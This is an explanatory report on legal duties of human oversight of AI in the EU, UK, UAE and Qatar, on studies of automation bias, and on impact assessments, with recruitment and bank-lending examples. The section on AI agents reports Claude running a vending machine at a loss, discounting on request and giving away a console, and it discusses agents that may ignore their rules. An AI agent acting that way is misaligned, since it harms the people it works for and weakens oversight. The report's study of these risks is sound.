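The duty still covers staff and anyone else who operates AI on the organisation's behalf. The organisation must take into account their technical knowledge, experience, education and training, as well as the context in which they use the system and the people it affects. A single introductory video for everyone might therefore not be enough for recruiters who use a ranking tool every day. An employer that provides a suitable course has probably complied, even if some recruiters learn little from it.

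In the preamble to the amendment, the legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms. They cited data on that burden but gave no figures. They also wrote that literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". That is an odd reason to weaken an obligation, because the organisations that already treat literacy as a priority needed the rule least.

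The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives. These examples and recommendations could eventually give organisations a clearer idea of what training is adequate, but they would not restore the old standard.

The amendment to Article 4 does not lower the standard for overseers of high-risk systems. Even if an employer need not guarantee anyone's literacy under Article 4, Article 26(2) is the more specific rule, and it concerns the qualities that the overseer actually has. Offering a course would not be enough if the overseer had never taken it or had not understood it.

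The timing matters more, because until December 2027 a recruiter who oversees a CV-sorting tool in the EU benefits only from the weaker duty in Article 4. This may remain true for years afterwards if the tool falls under the exemption for systems already on the market.

### Taking part in a decision and overseeing a system

EU data protection law already requires human involvement in some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the former UK version, whose first paragraph is the same. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

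Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act call for different kinds of human involvement. They distinguish a person who acts as a gate from one who acts as a switch. A loan officer is a gate if no loan can go ahead without their approval, and a switch if the system grants loans by itself and the officer can step in to stop or change them.

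Baum and Laux read the wording of Article 22 as a test of whether a person was present in the chain that led to the decision. Under Article 14, the test is whether the person was an effective overseer, which requires preparation and a real capacity to intervene. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it is present but provides no oversight. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person who supervises an automatic process may protect people better than one who must approve every case.

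The employer in Lyon uses a chatbot to select the best 20 applicants. If its recruiters can inspect the full ranking, add someone to the list and switch the chatbot off, that would go a long way towards effective oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. But if they look only at the top 20, no person has taken part in rejecting the other applicants. Those applicants could still argue that the employer had made a solely automated decision about them, contrary to Article 22 of the GDPR. The employer would then have to show that an exception applied.

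The contrast between presence and effectiveness is less sharp in practice than the wording suggests. European data protection authorities have long treated a token review as insufficient under Article 22, and their guidelines call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice has also made the article harder to avoid. As Baum and Laux note, it held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The case concerned scores that lenders relied on heavily when deciding whether to offer a contract.

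The AI Act is also hard to reconcile with Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer as someone who stands outside the normal chain of decision and is not a necessary part of it. Under Article 14(5), the deployer cannot act on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it, which makes those people gates in Baum and Laux's sense. Baum and Laux offer their distinction between overseers and gates as a conceptual proposal rather than an interpretation of the Act's terms, and it works better as a way to design oversight than as a legal test.

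A recruiter who makes hiring decisions with a tool's help is often also the obvious person to oversee the tool. Baum and Laux warn that someone in both roles can lose the critical distance that oversight needs. They propose adding independent layers of oversight. For instance, someone outside the recruitment team could look for patterns across hundreds of shortlists, and a compliance officer could check that reviews take place. They also suggest that the system could flag cases where the recruiter's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

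### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

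The new articles appear in the UK GDPR, which still carries its EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

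Article 22C applies when a decision is both significant and solely automated. The organisation must then:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention from the organisation
- let them contest it

A UK organisation can therefore usually choose when to involve people. A lender can have an officer properly consider every application before deciding, in which case Article 22C does not apply. Or it can let software refuse applicants automatically and have staff ready to intervene for those who ask. Applicants who don't ask may then receive a decision that no person has considered.

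Article 22B removes that choice for some decisions. An organisation may use special category data, such as data about health or ethnicity, to take a significant decision solely by automated means only if the person has given explicit consent to the processing on which the decision is entirely based, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The article also bans solely automated significant decisions where the organisation's legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of public-interest purposes approved in advance by law.

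Article 22D allows the Secretary of State to specify by regulations that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore apply the safeguards to decisions that staff approve in seconds, or exempt those decisions. Regulations can also add to the safeguards or specify measures that do not satisfy them, but they cannot amend Article 22C. Parliament must approve the regulations.

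Police and other law enforcement bodies have parallel rules in the Data Protection Act 2018. These rules came fully into force on the same day, according to the official annotations to *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). They use the same test of meaningful involvement, but a legal effect counts only if it is adverse to the person.

### What the UK regulator expects of reviewers

The fullest explanation of the test is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. For human involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

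- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The list largely overlaps with Articles 14(4) and 26(2) of the AI Act. An organisation operating in both the UK and the EU could reasonably use one training programme and one written statement of reviewers' powers. The ICO is stricter about individual cases, however, and expects the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about a person before the organisation puts it into effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they would leave some decisions unchecked. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

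Designing the system or entering its data does not count as involvement in its later decisions. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software uses a profile of each customer to decide whether to offer a higher credit limit, and staff review a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO does not consider this meaningful human involvement. By contrast, if a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning, the involvement is meaningful. The ICO does not describe how closely the manager examines the data, so the example gives little help with harder cases, in which a reviewer looks at everything briefly and nearly always agrees with the system.

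The approach is awkward for the Leeds employer whose chatbot ranks job applicants. If 500 people apply and recruiters read only the 20 highest-ranked CVs, the recruiters are involved in choosing among those 20 but not in rejecting the other 480. Checking a sample of 50 rejected CVs would not protect the remaining 430 applicants. The employer could have a recruiter consider every CV before rejecting anyone, but this would remove much of the saving. Or it could accept that the rejections are automated and provide the four safeguards, as long as Article 22B does not prevent this.

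Many employers may not realise that they face this choice. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" (quoted in Chambers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). This sample is too small to show how common the mistake is nationally, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

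The guidance is a draft that the ICO (2026) consulted on from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and no final version appears to have been published since. The five criteria show how the regulator understands the law, but the details will probably change.

A nominal review, in which someone clicks "approve" without thinking, has different consequences under the three sets of rules:

| Rule | When a person must act | Likely result of a nominal review |
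|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | While the system is in use, when intervention is needed | The deployer may be in breach for assigning an unsuitable or unsupported overseer; the provider may be in breach if the design made real oversight impossible |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision takes effect | The decision probably counts as solely automated and is unlawful unless an exception applies |
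| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Before each decision takes effect | The decision counts as solely automated; it can still be lawful if the organisation provides the safeguards and complies with Article 22B |

### The UAE law on AI in federal entities

The UAE's new federal decree-law covers AI that ministries and other federal entities use. Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, reports that it lets those entities use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without first amending each law that gives them their powers. The government is also preparing to use AI much more widely. In November 2026 the Cabinet reviewed plans for an AI assistant called Mira, which is due to be available to all users of government services from March 2027.

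The law requires human review and oversight of the systems' decisions, recommendations, procedures and other outputs. According to Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026), the oversight must be proportionate to the nature of the use, its level of risk and the system's autonomy. These factors closely resemble those in Article 14(3) of the EU Act.

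The decree-law permits different forms of oversight, under rules that the Cabinet has yet to issue. The choice of forms matters because an official who checks a decision before it takes effect can prevent a mistake, whereas weekly audits can improve later decisions but may come after people have already lost a permit or a payment. The Cabinet's rules will also cover supervisory responsibility, so they may settle who must oversee a system and what qualifications that person needs. Al Bayan mentions no equivalent of the four qualities in Article 26(2).

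The UAE law goes further than the EU Act on discretionary powers. An AI system may not exercise discretion in place of the competent authority, although it may analyse the case and prepare a recommendation. A system could presumably issue a licence that the law grants to everyone who meets fixed conditions, unless another law expressly prohibited automation. But if the decision depends on whether granting the licence would be in the public interest, an official has to make that judgement. Using AI also does not transfer or delegate any of the entity's legal powers to the system, so the entity remains responsible for the result.

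The law does not apply to AI that only generates content, analyses information or makes suggestions, and that cannot independently determine a course of action or carry out procedures using other tools or systems. It is therefore aimed mainly at AI agents, which can take a series of actions by themselves. A tool that advised an official to refuse a permit would apparently fall outside the law, even if the official nearly always agreed. Under the EU Act, by contrast, a high-risk system stays high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. Article 14 also singles out systems that provide recommendations as a particular source of automation bias.

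Where the law applies, the entity must tell a particular person if AI played a substantial part in preparing a decision or procedure with legal effects on them, subject to confidentiality and security. People also keep any existing rights to complain, object or appeal. Al Bayan does not mention a new right to have a person reconsider the case, like the one in Article 22C of the UK GDPR.

The decree-law covers federal entities, their committees, and organisations and individuals that carry out government tasks for them, so it could bind a contractor that processes applications for a ministry. It does not cover private companies' own use of AI, or use in free zones, including the DIFC and the ADGM. However, the Cabinet may regulate the use of AI in some professions that federal entities supervise.

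### Oversight in Qatar's guidelines

Qatar has spread its guidance on oversight across several documents. The National Cyber Security Agency issued its Guidelines for Secure Usage and Adoption of AI in February 2024. According to Al-Khalifa in *FALQs*, a legal briefing from the Law Library of Congress, the guidelines stress human oversight and monitoring, and call for the people who manage high-impact systems to be able to exercise "meaningful and effective oversight". That wording covers both concerns found in the European rules, but the guidelines encourage organisations to act rather than require them to.

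The communications ministry (MCIT) has published two further documents, listed on its *Guidelines* page. One sets out principles for the ethical use of AI, and the other for its ethical development and deployment. They are meant to help both users and developers, according to Qatar News Agency's *MCIT outlines efforts to establish regulatory, ethical frameworks for AI use*. A hospital that bought a diagnostic tool would have reason to read both, because it would be using and deploying the tool.

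The Qatari law firm Al Ansari describes the development and deployment guidelines as non-binding and lists human oversight and accountability among their core principles. It also considers them an important sign of what regulators expect when organisations develop, buy or deploy AI.

The Qatar Central Bank's guideline, by contrast, binds the financial firms it licenses. According to Pinsent Masons' *Qatar Central Bank issues guidelines to ensure ethical use of AI*, the guideline includes guidance on human oversight as well as requirements on strategy, risk assessment and disclosure. A bank in Doha therefore has to take oversight more seriously as a legal matter than a retailer does, even if both use similar software to assess customers.

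Qatar may add a National Artificial Intelligence Policy to these documents; MCIT's *Policies and reports* page lists it as "upcoming". In August 2024, Oman opened a consultation on a draft national AI policy that would instruct organisations more directly. It would require mechanisms for human supervision and control of sensitive and high-impact AI decisions, and those decisions would have to be interpretable and traceable.

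## Whether assigned overseers catch errors

The duty to assign an overseer assumes that a trained person with authority will notice a bad output and correct it. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving people AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong or biased, and measuring how much it changes their decisions. In recent experiments, the advice changed the decisions of recruiters, bankers and doctors, but by very different amounts.

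Automation bias, or relying too much on a system's output, can lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis or overlook a tumour because the system did not flag it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a system's advice even when it is good. An overseer has to avoid both, so frequent overrides do not by themselves show good oversight.

### Recruiters and bankers advised by a biased system

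The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan. Professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had done well.

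The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both, and that favoured men strongly and Germans more weakly.

People using the generic system were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as the other group followed the fair system.

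Neither group followed its system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this was enough to change the results. Professionals working alone favoured women over comparable men. Those using the fair system showed no such preference, and those using the generic system discriminated against women.

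Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion. A biased system can therefore affect who gets a job even when its overseers are sceptical of it. The professionals also had their own biases, and their personal preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it.

The experiment paid professionals for picking strong performers, so it does not show how recruiters would behave if their employer told them to look for discrimination. Interviews with 13 of the participants afterwards gave some idea of what happens at work. These participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

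In an American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. HR Dive reports that participants who worked alone or with a neutral system chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the system was moderately biased, participants' preferences matched its bias. When the bias was severe, they followed the system's picks around 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

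The 55% and 90% figures come from different tasks, so the gap between them does not show that European professionals are more independent. The European participants saw a grade for each of six characteristics and chose between two people, which may have given them more reasons to disagree. In both experiments, the system's bias moved people's choices in the same direction.

### Doctors, training and lost skills

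Training is the obvious remedy, and a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

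Doctors who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who received the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not stop bad advice from making these doctors less accurate.

These findings raise doubts about Article 14, which asks only for awareness of automation bias, because the doctors had learned to be critical of AI and the professionals in the European experiment had received an explicit warning. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether a law should require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly.

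Overseers may also lose skill on the job. Heudel, Crochet and colleagues (2026), in *AI in medicine*, reviewed research published up to August 2025 on whether AI erodes doctors' expertise and found the evidence scarce but consistent. In one study, erroneous AI prompts led 27 breast radiologists, including experienced ones, to recall up to 12% more healthy patients for further tests.

The review reports that doctors who had become used to AI assistance found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they then did without it, down from 28.4% before clinics introduced the AI. Heudel and colleagues call the original study a randomised trial, but it was observational and compared the periods before and after the introduction, so other changes may explain the drop. If the effect is real, hospitals need to keep checking overseers' competence after appointing them.

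*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites another study, in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure doesn't show whether they made more or fewer errors than they would have without AI, so the AI may still have made them more accurate overall. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a regulator can see whether an organisation assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could override a wrong result in practice.

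### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies and argued from earlier evidence that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies make flawed tools look safe enough to adopt, and let the agencies and vendors responsible for a tool shift the blame when it causes harm.

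Green proposes regulating the institution instead. Before adopting a tool, a government agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after democratic public review and approval.

The newer experiments largely support Green's claim that people are unreliable overseers. The evidence that oversight makes flawed tools seem legitimate is more indirect. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes strong evidence that involving a person makes the public more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that the person reduces the risks. An overseer could therefore reassure people without protecting them. This does not show that any agency bought a worse tool because a policy required oversight. Researchers would have to study purchasing decisions to find that out.

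None of these experiments tested who is blamed after a failure, but *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* warns that clinicians might be held responsible for AI-written notes they did not fully produce.

The EU AI Act avoids part of Green's criticism because oversight only supplements the provider's other duties. The Act is more vulnerable on evidence, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) expressly requires anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. The Parliament Magazine opinion piece *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for the law to require such measurement. An employer using a recruitment tool, for example, could test its reviewers by slipping CVs with scores known to be wrong into their normal work and counting how many they corrected.

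### Training, workload and design

Some evidence suggests that overseers who fail under bad conditions might succeed under better ones, but the measured effects are modest. Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. Taking the test could raise by 13% the likelihood of choosing candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. That is a useful gain from a short exercise, but it is small compared with the influence of a severely biased system.

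Explanations do not reliably help overseers catch errors either. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after being told how it worked and using it for several rounds. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the biased system influenced the professionals even though they saw how much each characteristic contributed to a grade.

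In that experiment, changing the system did more than warning its users. The fair system removed the gender imbalance but not the bias over nationality. It was also less accurate, at about 85% compared with 91% or 92% for the generic system. The employer, rather than an individual reviewer, should decide whether fairer results justify that loss.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the same research, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test this proposal, but it is sensible because recruiters rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

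#### How long a reviewer has for each case

Workload is easier for an employer to change than human psychology. Suppose one reviewer handles 300 cases in an eight-hour day:

| Assumption | Calculation | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer spends the whole day on cases | 480 minutes ÷ 300 | 96 seconds |
| Breaks, meetings and other work take two hours | 360 minutes ÷ 300 | 72 seconds |
| The reviewer also makes 10 overrides that take 10 minutes each | 260 minutes ÷ 290 | 54 seconds for each other case |

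The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, about ten times the 72 seconds in the second row, but the planted errors still misled them.

Overrides add to the time pressure because each one takes as long as eight ordinary cases, so a reviewer who falls behind can catch up by agreeing with the system. If a proper review takes five minutes, one person can handle only 72 cases in six hours, and the employer needs five reviewers for 300 cases. An employer that assigns only one would struggle to show that it had provided the "necessary support" required by Article 26(2).

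Reviewers under pressure may also use AI to do their reviews. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune blames the volume of work. An employer that relied on such a review would think a person had checked the answers when a second AI system had done it.

### What laboratory studies cannot show

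Most of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on oversight consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies of such tasks, and has only begun to explore how people oversee AI in real workplaces. Wilson and colleagues used AI-written CVs, partly because real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get, as one of them, Aylin Caliskan, told the University of Washington.

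Errors are likely to be rarer in workplace tools than in the trial in Pakistan, which planted them in half of the cases, because an employer would hardly keep a tool that failed so often. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer has to find six errors in 300 cases. Long runs of correct results could make the reviewer less attentive than the doctors in the trial were. But a reviewer who uses the same tool every day may learn where it usually goes wrong, which nobody could learn from the six cases in the trial.

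Behaviour can also change over months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions in response to a risk assessment tool, then gradually returned towards their old habits. A short experiment would have recorded only the initial change.

Evidence from workplaces is sometimes more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child abuse hotline whose software had shown staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had information about the families beyond the score, whereas participants in experiments usually have nothing comparable.

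Laboratory tasks also tend to hold the system's input constant. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a live test in which 20 people each scanned the same five patients with an ultrasound machine that used AI. The system's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. Five patients are too few for a reliable estimate, but the test shows how an overseer can cause errors as well as miss them. This problem would not have appeared in a study that gave everyone the same stored images.

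The same article suggests that hospitals could measure oversight by recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. They would then count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI result, and how often they changed a wrong answer to a right one. An employer could do this with a sample of job applications, as long as recruiters gave their own view before seeing the AI score. But recruitment has no equivalent of a biopsy to show who was right, so the employer would need a second panel or some other standard to judge the answers against.

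### AI agents that act without pausing

Article 14 is harder to apply to AI agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month in 2025, Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to staff who asked. A later version, with improved models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

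A person approving each sale might have stopped the console but could easily have let through every small discount, because the losses from discounts mattered only in total. A person reading a monthly report would have seen that total only after the money had gone.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that this problem is built into agents. If a person has to approve every action, the agent loses the independence that makes it useful. If the person reviews only overall patterns, some harm will become visible too late to prevent. The workload calculation makes approving every action look even less realistic, because a reviewer with 72 seconds per case would have only 3.6 seconds per step if the agent took 20 steps.

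Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents may not be high-risk, in which case Article 14 would not apply to them. An agent that only orders office supplies is a likely example.

Baum and colleagues propose moving part of the oversight to before the agent starts. A person would set the rules, limits and values that the agent must respect, and the conditions under which it must stop and hand over to someone. After the run, the person would inspect the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and improve the rules for the next run.

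An employer might allow a recruitment agent to search for candidates and draft messages but not to reject anyone. The employer might also require the agent to stop if its shortlist left out nearly everyone over 50. Managers delegate to employees in a similar way, but an employee learns much of what matters to the firm from colleagues and can ask when unsure. Baum and colleagues think an agent cannot be relied on to do either, so the employer has to write down things it would never need to tell a human recruiter.

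Baum and colleagues consider this approach arguably compatible with Article 14. Rules written in advance would not be enough on their own, because the article requires people to be able to oversee a system while it is in use. The employer would still need a way to interrupt the agent and someone available when it stopped for help. Baum and colleagues accept this and present their proposal as an addition to live oversight.

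The approach can fail if the employer chooses the wrong rules, the technical version of those rules doesn't capture what the employer meant, the agent doesn't comply, or the person inspecting the logs misses the problem. Automation bias could easily return during that inspection, because the inspector would be relying partly on the agent's own account of why it acted.

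## Assessing risks before the system is used

Overseers miss errors, so an organisation needs to find out which errors to expect before anyone relies on the system. The EU AI Act divides this work between providers and deployers. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. Article 27 requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. Both duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses.

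UK organisations must already complete a data protection impact assessment, which involves most of the same work. Saudi Arabia has published a more detailed method than either, but following it is voluntary.

### The provider's risk management system

The Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Under Article 9, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the provider must plan, document and regularly update a process with four steps:

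1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that show up in post-market monitoring data.
4. Adopt measures that address the risks.

Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risks found in the whole process as far as technically feasible. A provider would therefore find it hard to justify ignoring misuse, even though the fourth step refers only to risks found in the first, which would leave misuse out.

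Article 9(5) also sets an order of preference. The provider should first try to eliminate a risk through design, then control what it cannot eliminate. It should also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Suppose the maker of a loan scoring tool finds that applicants' postcodes stand in for their ethnicity. If it can feasibly remove the postcode from the model, a warning in the instructions for use would not be enough.

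The risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not define "acceptable" or specify who decides. In practice the provider decides, and for credit scoring and recruitment systems it can complete the conformity assessment without an outside body. A market surveillance authority could later disagree with the provider's judgement.

The rules on testing are firmer. The provider must test the system before selling it, using measures and statistical thresholds that it set in advance, so it cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the results. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A provider that already follows risk management rules under other EU laws can combine the two processes.

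Article 9 covers only the risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider of a scoring tool can test whether its scores are accurate for recent immigrants, but it cannot know that one bank's loan officers are too busy to question a low score. A second assessment by the bank is therefore useful even if the provider has done its work well.

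### Which deployers must assess fundamental rights

Article 27 does not cover every deployer of a high-risk system. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty depends partly on who the deployer is and partly on how it uses the system. It covers:

- bodies governed by public law
- private organisations that provide public services, such as education, healthcare or social housing
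- any deployer that uses AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
- any deployer that uses AI to assess risk and set prices for individuals' life or health insurance

A phone company that uses AI to score customers before selling them handsets on credit would have to carry out an assessment, even though it is not a bank, while a bank that uses AI only to score companies would not have to.

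Article 27 requires public bodies and providers of public services to assess their use of any system on the Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. It does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A public hospital would therefore need an assessment for software that prioritises emergency patients, but not for an AI-assisted surgical robot.

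Most private employers that use recruitment AI do not have to complete an Article 27 assessment. Recruitment is a high-risk use, but the duty applies only to some deployers of recruitment systems, whereas it applies to all deployers of credit scoring systems. The employer in Lyon with the CV-ranking chatbot would be exempt if it were an ordinary private company. A public university using the same chatbot would have to complete an assessment. A private hospital probably would too, because the wording covers organisations that provide public services and does not limit the duty to the systems they use for those services.

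*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The criticism of its scope is persuasive for recruitment, since a biased ranking harms an applicant just as much whether the employer is public or private.

The exempt employer may still need to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. If so, Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires it to use the provider's instructions for that assessment. If the employer has become the chatbot's provider, it must also run the risk management process in Article 9.

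Widening Article 27 would not by itself produce good assessments. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many organisations that develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically.

The duty applies to a deployer's first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an assessment it made earlier or on one from the provider. It must update the information if it considers that any part has changed, which it can learn only by monitoring the system after launch.

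### Example: a bank scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank in Lille buys a tool that first goes on sale in January 2028 and scores applicants for personal loans from 0 to 100. The bank lends automatically to anyone who scores 40 or more, and a loan officer decides the rest. The tool is high-risk even if it only prepares the officer's work, because a system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people.

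Article 27(1) requires six elements. With invented figures, the bank might fill them in as follows:

| Required element | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | The tool scores every online application for a personal loan. Scores of 40 or more lead to an offer; an officer decides all others. |
| The period and frequency of use | Daily for two years from March 2028, for about 40,000 applications a year |
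| The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, including 5,000 a year who have lived in France for less than two years; joint borrowers; applicants' dependants |
| The specific risks of harm to those people | Wrong refusals, especially of recent arrivals; loans that borrowers cannot afford; indirect discrimination by ethnic origin |
| How the deployer will implement human oversight, following the instructions for use | Two trained officers review all scores below 40, can approve any of these loans and can switch the tool off |
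| What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Stop using scores for the affected group, reopen its refusals and report to the risk committee; a team outside the lending department handles complaints |

#### Estimating the risk to applicants

The fourth element needs the most work, because "the tool may be biased" would be true of almost any scoring system. The bank must take into account what the provider disclosed under Article 13. Suppose the instructions for use report that the tool gives a low score to 10% of recent arrivals who would repay a loan, and to 6% of other applicants who would repay. The bank can combine those rates with its own records:

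| Group | Applicants a year | Applicants who would repay | Of those, number with a score below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In France for less than two years | 5,000 | 4,500 | 450 (10%) |
| All others | 35,000 | 33,000 | 1,980 (6%) |
| Total | 40,000 | 37,500 | 2,430 |

If the tool were as accurate for recent arrivals as for everyone else, it would wrongly give low scores to 270 of them a year instead of 450. The difference of 180 people is a specific risk that the bank can act on, for example by asking for other evidence of income or by no longer using scores for people with short credit histories.

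The figures also affect how the officers should work. If 4,400 applicants a year score below 40, the 2,430 who would repay are 55% of them, so an officer who nearly always agreed with the tool would be wrong about this group more often than right. The bank would not have found this from the overall accuracy rate, which looks good because most applicants score above 40.

If the provider had left out the error rates for particular groups, the bank would have to ask for them or test the tool itself. The bank knows how long its applicants have lived in France, but probably not their ethnic origin. The European Union's 2026 amendment allows, but does not require, deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and is allowed only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The bank must also restrict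 access to the data and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

Article 27 does not set a scale for rating risks. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right. The method uses no numerical scores and does not average results across rights, so the bank could not offset a serious risk of discrimination with excellent data security. The bank does not have to use it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for the same researchers, states that it is not official EU guidance.

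#### Planning oversight and complaints

The bank can check whether its oversight plan is realistic. Over 220 working days, 4,400 low scores come to 20 a day. At 15 minutes per review, that is five hours of work a day, which one officer can manage if a second covers absences. If the bank raised the threshold from 40 to 50, more applicants would need a review and the bank would have to redo this calculation.

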